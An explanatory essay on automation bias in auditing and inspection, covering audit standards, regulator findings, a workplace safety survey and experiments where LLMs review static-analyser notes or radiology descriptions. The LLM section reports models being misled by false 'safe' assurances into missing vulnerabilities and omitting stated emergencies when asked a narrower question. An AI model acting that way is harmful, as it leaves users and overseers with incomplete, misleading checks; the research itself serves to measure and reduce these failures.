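Suppose the auditor also draws 300 entries at random from the 999,600, checks each one thoroughly and finds no errors. If more than about 1% of the 999,600 were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% are wrong.

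This conclusion doesn't depend on how well the software works, because every unflagged entry had the same chance of being in the sample. The 25% error rate among the 400 exceptions cannot be applied to the unflagged entries, because the software flagged those 400 for being unusual.

The sample could still miss a large misstatement. An error rate of one per cent would mean nearly 10,000 wrong entries among the 999,600, and at £2,000 each they would overstate profit by about £20 million. If 900 wrong entries were left, as in the third case, there would be about a three-in-four chance that the sample contained none of them. Ruling out a rate that low takes a much larger sample or other evidence, such as a stock count or confirmation from the company's bank.

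Checking the exceptions that software flags is far better than random sampling for finding rare errors. In each of the three cases, a random sample of 400 from the original ledger would most likely have contained no wrong entries, whereas the software's list contained 100. But it is a mistake to treat that list as a sample of the entries the software did not flag.

### What the standards require

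ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing the quality of an audit, lists automation bias among the unconscious biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism. The IAASB defines it as "a tendency to favor output generated from automated systems", even when reasoning or contradictory information casts doubt on that output. In its example, an auditor checking the value of a company's inventory notices that the recorded cost of timber has risen sharply, although timber prices have been falling. The auditor accepts the figure anyway because the company built its costing system for this purpose.

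That is a commission error. The definition fits the 999,600 unflagged entries less well, because an auditor who has not opened an entry usually has no contradictory information to disregard. The IAASB's broader term, overreliance, covers this case too, since it includes assuming that a tool's output is fit to use without considering it further. Accepting output in this way is easy when software that calculates materiality requires an explanation only if the auditor changes its proposed figure. The IAASB suggests asking why the proposed figure was appropriate, so that agreeing also takes some thought.

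In its 2023 guidance, the IAASB calls unflagged entries non-exceptions. It says they need no further investigation for that particular test, but the auditor still needs enough evidence about the whole population, which may come from work elsewhere in the audit or from separate procedures. Surprisingly, in the same passage it reminds auditors to watch for false positives, which occur among the exceptions, even though the danger among non-exceptions is a false negative.

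The American amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor can test every item, a representative sample or specific items of interest. Whichever method the auditor uses, when investigating an item that needs a closer look, the auditor should determine whether it indicates a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls.

Under a new paragraph, an auditor who chose specific items to test should also determine whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the remaining items contain a misstatement that is material, alone or combined with others. If there is, the auditor should test for it. The PCAOB describes this as a reminder of existing duties.

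Some commenters on the draft asked whether testing every item and finding no exceptions provides sufficient evidence. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary. It said an auditor who has matched all invoices to shipments might also need to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts.

The paragraph on remaining items applies when the auditor selects specific items to test. This leaves a gap, because an auditor could argue that software which tests a million entries has selected them all, so none remain. The general duty to obtain enough evidence would still apply, but the auditor would have to recognise that one test of every entry may not meet it. A plain requirement to justify accepting the unflagged entries would have been harder to overlook.

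### What regulators have found in practice

The FRC's 2025 review covered Britain's six largest audit firms. Most had well-established procedures for approving a tool before auditors used it, and all six tested whether tools worked as intended. But none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored their tools mainly counted how many teams were using the most popular ones, typically to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets, which could encourage people to use a tool but would not show whether it helps.

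Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their approval documents, though others said they explained limitations in training and guidance. Testing that a tool works as intended also doesn't show how many errors it misses. Software designed to flag weekend entries can flag every one and still miss most of the wrong entries in the ledger. To estimate how many it misses, a firm would need to compare its results with errors that auditors found by other means. The FRC gathered its evidence in 2024, so practice may have improved since.

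Inspectors from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, have found that on actual audits some auditors did not properly evaluate information supplied by the company, and others did not properly evaluate items that their software had identified. Auditors can therefore neglect exceptions as well as the entries that pass.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) describes an auditor who uses AI to find and summarise any leases in a set of contracts. The summary may be accurate, but the auditor mistakes it for a summary of the whole contracts and does not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. As with the workshop's misdrilled bolt holes, the software never checked for these obligations.

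The FRC also describes two hypothetical uses of AI that treat unflagged material differently. In one, AI summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and the auditor must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete. In the other, AI scores sales contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly, and the auditor tests only those that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews the individual scores. The firm tells its auditors to watch for signs that the untested contracts are riskier than expected, but they would have to notice those signs mostly while examining contracts that the AI had selected.

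The second approach is defensible. Even before AI, auditors often chose which contracts to test according to risk and left many untested. In the example, the firm first tests the software on a varied set of contracts and takes account of any other audit work on the same revenue. The FRC adds that a firm may reasonably accept a higher chance of mistakes from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to find a material error. But conclusions about each item in a large population may be weaker than those from traditional testing, and the FRC warns firms not to overstate them.

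By July 2026, some British firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the work, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). The inspection results offer limited reassurance. Inspectors judged 79% of 116 audits to be good or need only limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier, and the number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three.

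The review's summary of common causes of poor audit work includes relying too much on last year's audit and failing to challenge what managers say, but not relying too much on software. Firms have routinely used data analytics on journal entries and revenue for several years. Journal testing was among the six areas inspected most often, but not among the six with the most significant findings. Revenue was in both groups, with findings in 24% of the inspections that covered it, though the findings had no common theme.

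These results are weak evidence that over-reliance is rare. Inspectors assess whether auditors did enough work and reached reasonable conclusions, and they do not recheck the unflagged entries in every ledger. If a firm's software missed 900 small errors and nobody else noticed them, an inspector could easily miss them too. Better evidence would have to come from the firms, which were not measuring the effect in 2024.

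### Auditors who discount a machine's evidence

Auditors can also give software too little weight. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Benjamin Commerford and colleagues describe an experiment in which auditors assessed a complex estimate made by a company's managers. All of them received evidence that contradicted the estimate, but those who received it from their firm's AI system proposed smaller adjustments than those who received it from a human specialist. The difference was greater when the managers had based their estimate on relatively objective inputs.

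The researchers attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice from a computer more than the same advice from a person. However, the experiment compared two sources of advice and did not establish how much weight the advice deserved, so auditors may have given the AI too little weight, the specialist too much, or both.

It also tested only evidence that contradicted the managers. An auditor who accepts such evidence has to challenge the client and defend a different figure. When a test finds no exceptions, the result agrees with the company's records and the auditor can move on without doing either. The same person might resist software that reports a problem and readily accept software that reports none, because both responses save effort and leave the managers' figures unchanged.

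This explanation is plausible, but that experiment did not test it. The IAASB and the FRC use invented cases to show how auditors might accept a clean result too readily, but these cases are not evidence of how often auditors do so. In a direct test, auditors would receive a ledger with a material error that the software had not flagged and a clue to the error elsewhere in the audit file. The test would compare how many auditors found the error with and without the software's clean result.

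Some auditors avoid the software altogether. The PCAOB found that uncertainty about how regulators would view technology-assisted analysis may have made some auditors reluctant to use it, and hoped that clearer rules would help. A firm that avoids the software could miss the 100 errors that the exceptions would have revealed. Warnings about over-reliance could make auditors more reluctant unless they also explain what the software does well.

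### Safety procedures and records

Safety auditors check whether a workplace has sound procedures and follows them. If software screens a year of maintenance records and selects 20 for attention, the auditor must still decide what to conclude about the rest, as with a ledger. Missing records are a problem here too, because a safety check that nobody carried out may have left no record for the software to screen.

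AI also drafts some of the procedures themselves, such as lockout procedures, which list the steps for cutting off a machine's power before someone works on it. Like Bertović's trainees, an auditor checking such a list may overlook what is missing from it. Finding a missing step requires knowing the machine well enough to work out the steps independently.

TRADESAFE, an American company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades in September 2026. According to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026), 399 of them had some knowledge of how their employer produced safety documents, and 51% of those said that it used generative AI to help write them. Overall, 49% of respondents said that someone independently reviewed the AI's drafts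 before use, but the answers varied greatly by role:

| Role | Reported independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

The workers and leaders did not necessarily share an employer, so the gap does not prove that leaders were wrong about their own companies. Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, said in EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) that leaders may assume a check has happened when those closest to the work know it has not. An auditor could find out whether a check happened at any one site by asking who reviewed a procedure and what they changed.

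Of all respondents, 36% reported seeing an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement or a missing step, and 20% reported seeing a harmful outcome or near miss that they linked to such an error. The survey gives no comparable figures for documents written by people, so it cannot show that AI made the documents worse. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in concern about lockout procedures.

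The survey included a randomised scenario in which a procedure with missing steps led to a serious injury. When AI had drafted the procedure and nobody had reviewed it, 56% of respondents blamed the company's leaders or its safety department. The share was 39% when someone had reviewed the draft, even though the reviewer had evidently not corrected the fault. A company can therefore gain some protection from blame by having a person sign off AI drafts, whether or not that person finds the faults.

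## When the auditor is itself a language model

Software companies now use two programs together to check some of their code. A static analyser, which examines source code without running it, marks lines that look dangerous. A language model then reads the analyser's notes alongside the code and decides whether there is a real flaw. The model therefore does the inspector's job, with the analyser as its decision aid.

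Companies want language models to screen static analysers' alarms because so many of those alarms are false. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers had judged 328 of them false, after spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. With the best method, four language models dismissed 94% to 98% of these false alarms. They also dismissed between 13 and 26 of the 105 real bugs, depending on the model, and those bugs stay hidden if nobody reviews the dismissals.

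These figures leave out the bugs that the analyser never flagged, and there may be many. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that, on one set of test problems, two common analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. They chose this set partly because analysers rarely raise alerts on it, so the figure isn't typical. But where sensitivity is that low, a missing alert is almost no evidence that a program is secure. Even with no false alarms, it would lower the odds of a flaw by less than 6%.

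### True and false notes about the same code

In *Trusting the Tool*, ZhiHong Liu and Shuyao Gao tested what language models do when the notes are wrong. They used 916 pairs of functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program. Each pair contained a function with a known vulnerability and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies carried out 16,572 audits, each meant to end in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

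Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser so that they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, such as looking up an entry in a table, the notes listed the checks that the code always makes first and any that were missing. They then falsified the notes in two ways. A false assurance described a check that the vulnerable function didn't have. In one case, the note cited line 12 as the place where the code rejects negative numbers, but line 12 only ended the function. A false alarm reported that the repaired function lacked a check that it actually had. A careful reading of the function could expose either kind.

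A note can change a verdict just by drawing attention to the right operation, even if the note is false. To separate this effect from the effect of what the note says, Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same function. The table shows the results for the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found: true notes | Vulnerable functions found: false assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes | Repaired functions cleared: false alarms |
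|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

The figures for deepseek-v4-pro come from fewer than 30 functions of each kind, and its 14-point fall was not statistically significant. False assurances significantly reduced the detection of real flaws in four of the seven other models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. Accuracy rose in two of them, apparently because the alarm led the model to the operation, where it found the check that had been reported missing.

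The models' written answers fit this explanation. deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. Most of the other models showed a similar gap, though qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

False assurances might be harder to refute, since disproving one means showing that a check appears nowhere in the function. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check the notes. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so during the audits it had evidently accepted many assurances that it could have refuted. It also wrongly rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true assurances. Its apparently careful checking of warnings may therefore be partly a general tendency to reject them.

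In the vulnerable functions, the comparison also removes a true warning and adds a false assurance, and either change could make the model miss the flaw. A side experiment suggests that losing the warning matters a good deal. With the assurances deleted and the risky operations listed without comment, deepseek-chat did no better than with the false assurances. Failing to mention a missing check may therefore be about as harmful as falsely stating that the check exists. This is only an inference from one model and 83 functions, but it bears more directly on missing flags than the main result does.

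Giving two of the configurations all of the analyser's correct findings raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Models don't always question alarms, either. When Lunghi and colleagues had three models write programs, an analyser flagged a network setting that the task required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions put the task first. One of the three was DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which had disputed false alarms in 75% of its answers in Liu and Gao's experiment. Writing code differs from auditing it, and the alert was a reasonable general warning rather than a false statement about the code. Still, a model that checks alarms in one context may not do so in another.

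### Models that flag almost everything

The qwen-plus model called 77% of the functions vulnerable even when the notes were true, and it cleared fewer than a third of the repaired ones. A model that flags this much code finds most flaws whatever the notes contain, and false alarms can hardly make it flag more. Its accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much it relies on the notes, even though the table makes it look immune to false assurances.

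Liu and Gao devised a measure that is less sensitive to this. They calculated how much more often a model called a vulnerable function safe when given false assurances than when given true notes, and how much more often it called a repaired function vulnerable when given false alarms than when given true notes. They subtracted the second figure from the first. A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would score zero.

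They had devised the measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction before testing it on the other seven. On average, false assurances moved those seven models 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average score was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). The exception was kimi-k2.6, which called 79% of functions vulnerable when given true notes and hardly responded to either kind of false note. The measure can't fully correct for such a strong tendency, because a model that already calls most functions vulnerable can't move much further in that direction.

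The first impression of qwen-plus was misleading. In a later test on 300 new pairs, false assurances cut its detection of real flaws from 89% to 78%.

Simpler cues have a different effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", without giving a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 percentage points more of the real flaws after "VULNERABLE" than after "SAFE", but its false alarms rose by 32 points. GPT 5.2 found nine points fewer of the real flaws after "VULNERABLE". Across all the cues tested, detections and false alarms rose and fell together by almost the same amount, so the cues changed how readily the models reported flaws without making them better at recognising them. Patterson and Kunar's written messages had much the same effect on people looking at mammograms.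 A bare verdict contains nothing that a model can check in the code, which may be why Shahriar and colleagues did not find the imbalance that Liu and Gao did.

### Checking each note in a separate step

Liu and Gao tried several ways of telling the model not to trust the notes. The most promising one reworded every assurance as something the tool had reported and the model should verify. It raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on 192 new pairs the rise was only from 38% to 45% and could have been chance. They had picked it as the best of four methods using the same functions on which they first measured its success, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Printing the cited line of code next to each note didn't help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note.

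They had more success when they had the model check the analyser's notes in a separate call before the audit. In that call, the model received the function and the notes, marked each note as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quoted the code that settled it. The audit then started afresh with the notes that had not been refuted and a list of those that the code contradicted. Simply withholding the refuted notes helped less, as did having the model reach a verdict before it saw any notes.

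This time the researchers settled on the method and their predictions before running the final test on 300 unseen pairs. The detection rate for deepseek-chat under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and it did not fall when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by five points with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant. The method needs twice as many calls to the model.

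The gain for deepseek-chat was larger than the original harm from false assurances, which had lowered its detection by only about six points compared with true notes in the same test. Refuting an assurance probably does more than remove a false belief, because it also identifies a missing check. If so, verifying an analyser's assurances could be a way to find flaws as well as a safeguard.

It is less clear why the method helped one model more than the other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) offers a possible reason. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. A model can evidently check something correctly without the result affecting its verdict. After the separate check, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in twice as many of its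 answers as before, whereas qwen-plus disputed them no more often.

All these audits covered short C and C++ functions, examined without the rest of the program, and most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. None of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. GPT 5.2's contrary response to a bare verdict is a reason to test those companies' models separately.

### Findings that a model leaves out

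A language model can also omit a serious problem because the question was about something else. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology descriptions and gave them to four models with different instructions. Each description mentioned a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest.

| Model | Mentioned the emergency when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule | Mentioned it when asked for all significant findings |
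|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | about 100% |

When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the emergency. They were following an explicit instruction, so the results in the first column are more worrying, because there nobody had told the models not to mention anything else. The figures may be somewhat too low, since the two models that scored the answers saw only the first 1,500 characters of each. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later and had the scoring models read the full answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the emergency in about 20% of cases.

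The omissions were easy to overlook because the models usually did the requested work properly, completing 91% of the nodule work-ups in that repeat. More capable models didn't necessarily do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned at most 9% of the emergencies under the narrower instructions. GPT-5 mentioned none in its usable answers, though for the work-up request Shin could compare only nine of 24 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned at least 83%, even when the instructions forbade it.

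A missing finding is harder to interpret when the auditor is a language model than when it is a fixed-purpose detector. A crack detector looks only for cracks, and its owner can measure how many it misses. A language model may not mention a problem because there is none, because the model failed to recognise one, or because the request didn't seem to call for mentioning it, and the answer looks the same in all three cases.

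The model's sensitivity also depends on what it is asked to do, so its owner cannot measure a single value. Suppose that one scan in 100 shows an emergency and the model never reports one falsely. If someone asks GPT-4o for all significant findings, an answer that mentions no emergency practically rules one out. If the request is for a nodule work-up, an answer that mentions no emergency lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.92%. A user who has seen the model report collapsed lungs before could easily assume that the second answer also rules out an emergency.

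Prompt wording also affects how well models audit code. Shahriar and colleagues found that models detected about 20 percentage points more of the flaws in C and C++ code when asked to identify violations of security guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them, though false alarms also rose. In an early trial by Liu and Gao, deepseek-chat judged both versions of a function correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without the analyser's notes. When given the analyser's points as a checklist, it did so in only five or six pairs, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list. This small trial suggests that a model that settles every listed concern may overlook a flaw that isn't on the list.

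### How far the likeness to people goes

People reviewing code can narrow their attention in a similar way. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs containing planted defects. Some started from a ChatGPT review that had found an average of 42% of the defects. They ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without a review. Those given ChatGPT's review kept most of its comments and tended to stay on the lines it had marked.

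Like mammogram readers who took a missing mark as reassurance, the language models did not report a flaw in plain view. But many of the explanations for the human result don't apply to the models. Each of Liu and Gao's audits began afresh, so a long run of accurate notes could not have made the model complacent. The model had no shift to finish, and its input contained the whole function, including line 12, which a human reader's eyes might never have reached. Liu and Gao describe the models as failing to look, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from the written answers and did not demonstrate it.

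Shin compares the omitted emergencies with an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla, though many had looked straight at it. Shin argues that in both cases the task determined what got reported, but accepts that the mechanisms probably differ. The radiologists apparently hadn't noticed the gorilla, whereas the models received a written description that named the emergency. This difference matters in practice because a radiologist who read that description would probably mention a collapsed lung even if the question was about a nodule.

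An omission of this kind can be easy to repair. Shin gave a second model 24 of GPT-4o mini's nodule reports, none of which mentioned the emergency, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to find anything critical that each report had left out. It found all 24 emergencies, but it also raised false alerts on three of 24 descriptions that contained no emergency. The model only had to pick out a finding that someone had already written down, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show how well it would catch a faint crack in a photograph or a missing check in a long program.

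## Countermeasures and how well they work

A company can run a second language model over the first one's report very cheaply, but getting a person to search beyond what an aid flags is harder. Many countermeasures help people reject wrong flags. These may reduce commission errors (acting on a wrong flag) without reducing omission errors (missing a problem the aid didn't flag), because when a flag is missing, people have nothing to show them where to look.

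### Warnings and training

Telling people about automation bias is the cheapest measure, but published accounts disagree about which kind of error it reduces. Skitka's report to NASA settles the question because it describes the experiment in full. In this follow-up to the flight-simulator study, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

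The experimenters gave each student one of three kinds of training. They told the first group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and the second group that they must. For the third group, they added an explanation of automation bias that covered both kinds of error and how to prevent them, and they told these students to keep watching the instruments even when the aid was silent.

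| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the mildest training, but crews who heard it still followed more than four in ten wrong instructions. Training had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment. The abstract of the journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

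The difference makes sense because checking an instruction takes one look at a known gauge, whereas catching an unannounced event means watching four gauges and a map for the whole flight. But training may still have had an effect despite the lack of significance. With 32 crews in each training group, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of half an event, which is more than a quarter of the average.

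Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. This made no significant difference to either kind of error. The prompt was unlikely to prevent omission errors because it appeared only when the aid announced something. A reminder printed beside each flag in the workshop would have the same weakness, since the inspector would never see it on an unflagged part.

### A second person

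Pairs did no better than students flying alone. If both members of a pair had watched independently and as carefully as a lone student, pairs should have missed fewer than half as many unannounced events as lone students did. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size.

The second student had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both students were responsible for watching the instruments, so each may also have left some of the watching to the other. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

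A second person can help if both people search the whole item. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier research in which two people judging the same mammogram missed fewer rare cancers than one person did, whether they worked in the same room or separately. A workshop that pays for a second inspector should therefore have both inspectors search every part, rather than share responsibility for a tray. Hiding the system's flags from one of them would probably also help, because a missing flag could then not mislead both. A second inspector roughly doubles the cost of inspection, which is why the Swedish screening trial kept the second reader only for higher-risk mammograms.

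### Accountability

Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less of it. But in a 1998 experiment with airline pilots, expecting to justify their use of the automation made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

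Professional pilots already answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's request that they do so may add little. Many inspectors also answer for theirs, because they sign for their work. But signing may do little to reduce omission errors if nobody discovers the cracks they miss. Holding inspectors accountable for parts the AI did not flag requires a way to find the defects they missed.

Inspectors could reject more sound parts if managers blame them for every missed crack but never for a false alarm, because they then have good reason to reject anything doubtful.

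### Practice with a failing aid

People can also learn about an aid's failures by experiencing them. Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 participants and an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

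In the later life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an early failure of the aid also made people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The evidence for letting people experience failures is better than the evidence for simply warning them, because even the participants who saw no early failure had heard that the aid was imperfect.

Both results concern wrong diagnoses, so they do not show that practice reduces omission errors. The workshop could run an equivalent exercise by giving inspectors a practice batch containing cracks that the software is known to miss, then showing them the cracks they missed. This might take an hour or two per inspector, plus the time needed to collect suitable parts. It would also show inspectors the software's misses, which they seldom see. But if the practice batch suggests that the software misses far more than it does, inspectors may start to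 ignore its correct flags.

### Deciding before seeing the marks

People who must give an answer before seeing the aid's output cannot treat the absence of a mark as a reason not to search. US rules for older mammography software required readers to first examine the image without the software's output.

Kunar tested this order with 20 students, who looked for cancers that the researchers had pasted into mammograms. In each of two conditions, they judged 1,000 images, 100 of which had a cancer. The aid marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put a mark in the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. In one condition the marks were there from the start. In the other, participants gave an answer, then saw any marks and answered again.

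Deciding first reduced misses from 29% to 21% without a significant change in false alarms. The benefit depended on what the aid had done:

| Output of the aid | Effect of deciding first |
|---|---|
| Mark on the cancer | More misses (11%, up from 6%) |
| Mark in the wrong place | Fewer misses |
| No mark | No significant difference |

The procedure did not clearly help with unmarked cancers, the case that matters most here. Each participant saw only 20 of them in each condition, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

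The gain on cancers with misplaced marks may not have come from better searching either. Participants took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and only half a second over their second, so they probably did not search again. Kunar thinks they treated the mark as a sign that they had missed something. They only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so they could get credit for one they never saw. In the workshop, an inspector who looked again at the marked smear would recognise it as dye and pass the cracked part.

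People may also search less carefully the first time if they know the marks are coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers looked at less of an image before seeing the marks than when they expected no marks. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that the aid acts as a "safety net" that gives readers a false sense of security.

Kunar doubts this explanation because participants found more cancers when they decided before seeing the aid's marks than when they saw the marks immediately. But the experiment had no group without the aid, so deciding first could still be worse than an ordinary unaided search.

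The procedure still allows the raised threshold that Alberdi and colleagues describe, because an inspector can leave a doubtful line out of the first answer and wait for the boxes. A workshop could discourage this by withholding the boxes on a random tenth of the parts, without saying which parts until the inspector had answered, so that the first answer would sometimes be the only one. Comparing first answers from this arrangement with those from shifts without the software would show whether the threshold had risen. Kunar recommends deciding first as the default in all clinical settings, but an experiment with 20 students cannot support so broad a recommendation. Deciding first also takes more time, because every item needs two answers.

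### Marks only on request

A less demanding procedure lets people give a first answer and then choose whether to see the marks. In Kunar's other experiment, 19 students asked for the marks on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

Showing the marks only on request did not significantly change how often participants missed unmarked cancers. Participants did not request the marks significantly more often when there was a cancer, so they were not saving the aid for the cases where they needed it. When they did request the marks, they relied on them in much the same way as on automatic marks.

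Showing marks on request may still suit work where false alarms are a serious problem, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to reduce omission errors. Two earlier studies had found benefits. Kunar suggests that one differed because a large share of its cases were cancers, and the other because it awarded points for good performance, which may have encouraged people to use the aid more. Kunar discarded 14% of the data, mostly responses that were implausibly fast or slow, so some participants may not have been making a serious effort.

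### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help a person judge whether a flag is correct, but unflagged parts usually come without one. In the chocolate experiment, for example, the boxes made no significant difference when the system passed a faulty mould.

Newer results are not much more encouraging. In a 2025 study, detailed information about an AI system did not help baggage screeners explain its mistakes. In the 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, the program gave each mark a suspicion score, but readers still found far fewer of the cancers the program missed. Neither study compared the same aid with and without scores, so neither isolates the effect of showing confidence.

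Showing scores for unflagged items too could help reduce omission errors, because an inspector could give extra time to an item that scored just below the threshold. But the aid might also give a very low score to a crack it had failed to detect, and a score of 2% could reassure the inspector more than a missing box would. A more useful display might show what the software did not check, such as an area hidden by glare or a type of defect outside its training. This design is reasonable to test but is not an established remedy.

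There is better evidence against displaying an explicit all-clear. Patterson and Kunar found that people missed more cancers when the aid displayed one than when it displayed nothing. Suppliers can leave out messages such as "no defects found" at almost no cost.

### Seeded defects

A seeded defect is one that an organisation places in the work to test whether inspectors catch it. The threat images that airports project into X-rays of real bags can serve this purpose, as did the test mammograms that Evans and colleagues used. Because the correct answer is known in advance, the organisation can detect misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

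Suppose the workshop seeds its ordinary unflagged parts with 50 cracked ones that the software misses, and the inspector finds 30 of them. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If the inspector found only 15, the rate would be 30%, with an interval of roughly 19% to 44%. Fifty seeded parts are therefore enough to reveal a fall as large as the one in the workshop example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the workshop would need nearly 400 seeded parts inspected with the aid and as many inspected without it.

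The choice of defects matters as much as their number. If the software flags most of the seeded cracks, the test mainly measures how inspectors respond to flags. To measure omission errors, a workshop needs to include cracks that the software misses and test inspectors both with and without the software.

Projected test images need particular care when a screening aid is also running. If the system adds a false bomb to the image after the aid has analysed it, the aid will never draw a frame around that bomb. Screeners might then learn to recognise test images, or conclude that the aid misses far more bombs than it does. A realistic test has to show any frame the aid would have drawn around a real bomb.

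Seeding might also improve detection by weakening the low-prevalence effect. Kunar reports that participants in the early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues missed 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, but 16% at a prevalence of 10%. Adding 50 cracked parts to the workshop's 9,415 unflagged ones would raise the share of cracked parts only from 0.1% to 0.6%. Reaching 10% would take more than 1,000 seeded parts, which is feasible with digital images but hardly with metal parts.

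Physical seeding also risks letting a cracked part leave the workshop. The workshop must give each seeded part a mark the inspector cannot see, then account for all of them before it releases the batch. In an audit, a firm would have to plant errors in a copy of the ledger rather than in the client's real accounts.

### Random checks of unflagged items

Seeded defects measure how well the inspector performs, but not how many real defects the aid misses. To estimate that number, the workshop can examine a random sample of unflagged parts with a more reliable method, ideally before the usual inspector sees them.

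If the residual defect rate is r, the chance that n randomly chosen parts are all free of cracks is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So if the workshop examines n parts and finds no cracks, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 crack-free parts.

That test is harder to pass than it may look. The workshop's residual defect rate is about 0.11%, so 3,000 random parts would all be sound only about 4% of the time. Even if the true rate were 0.02%, a fifth of the permitted rate, the sample would contain at least one cracked part about 45% of the time. The workshop would then need to check about 4,700 parts in total, with only one cracked, to support the same claim.

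The calculation also assumes that the second examination finds every crack. If it finds only 60%, the workshop needs to examine about 5,000 parts without finding a crack. At a minute each, this takes about 83 hours. An organisation can spread the work by checking a few parts every day, as long as neither the software nor the parts change in the meantime.

Random checks are a poor way to detect automation bias. In the workshop example, the aid causes only three extra misses among more than 9,400 unflagged parts, far too few for an ordinary sample to reveal. An organisation therefore needs seeded defects to measure how often people catch the aid's failures, as well as random checks to measure how often it fails.

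### Retesting after an update

Before inspectors use a new version of the aid, the workshop can run it on saved images of known cracks, including ones that earlier versions missed, to see what the update changed. Each test takes little staff time once the images have been collected.

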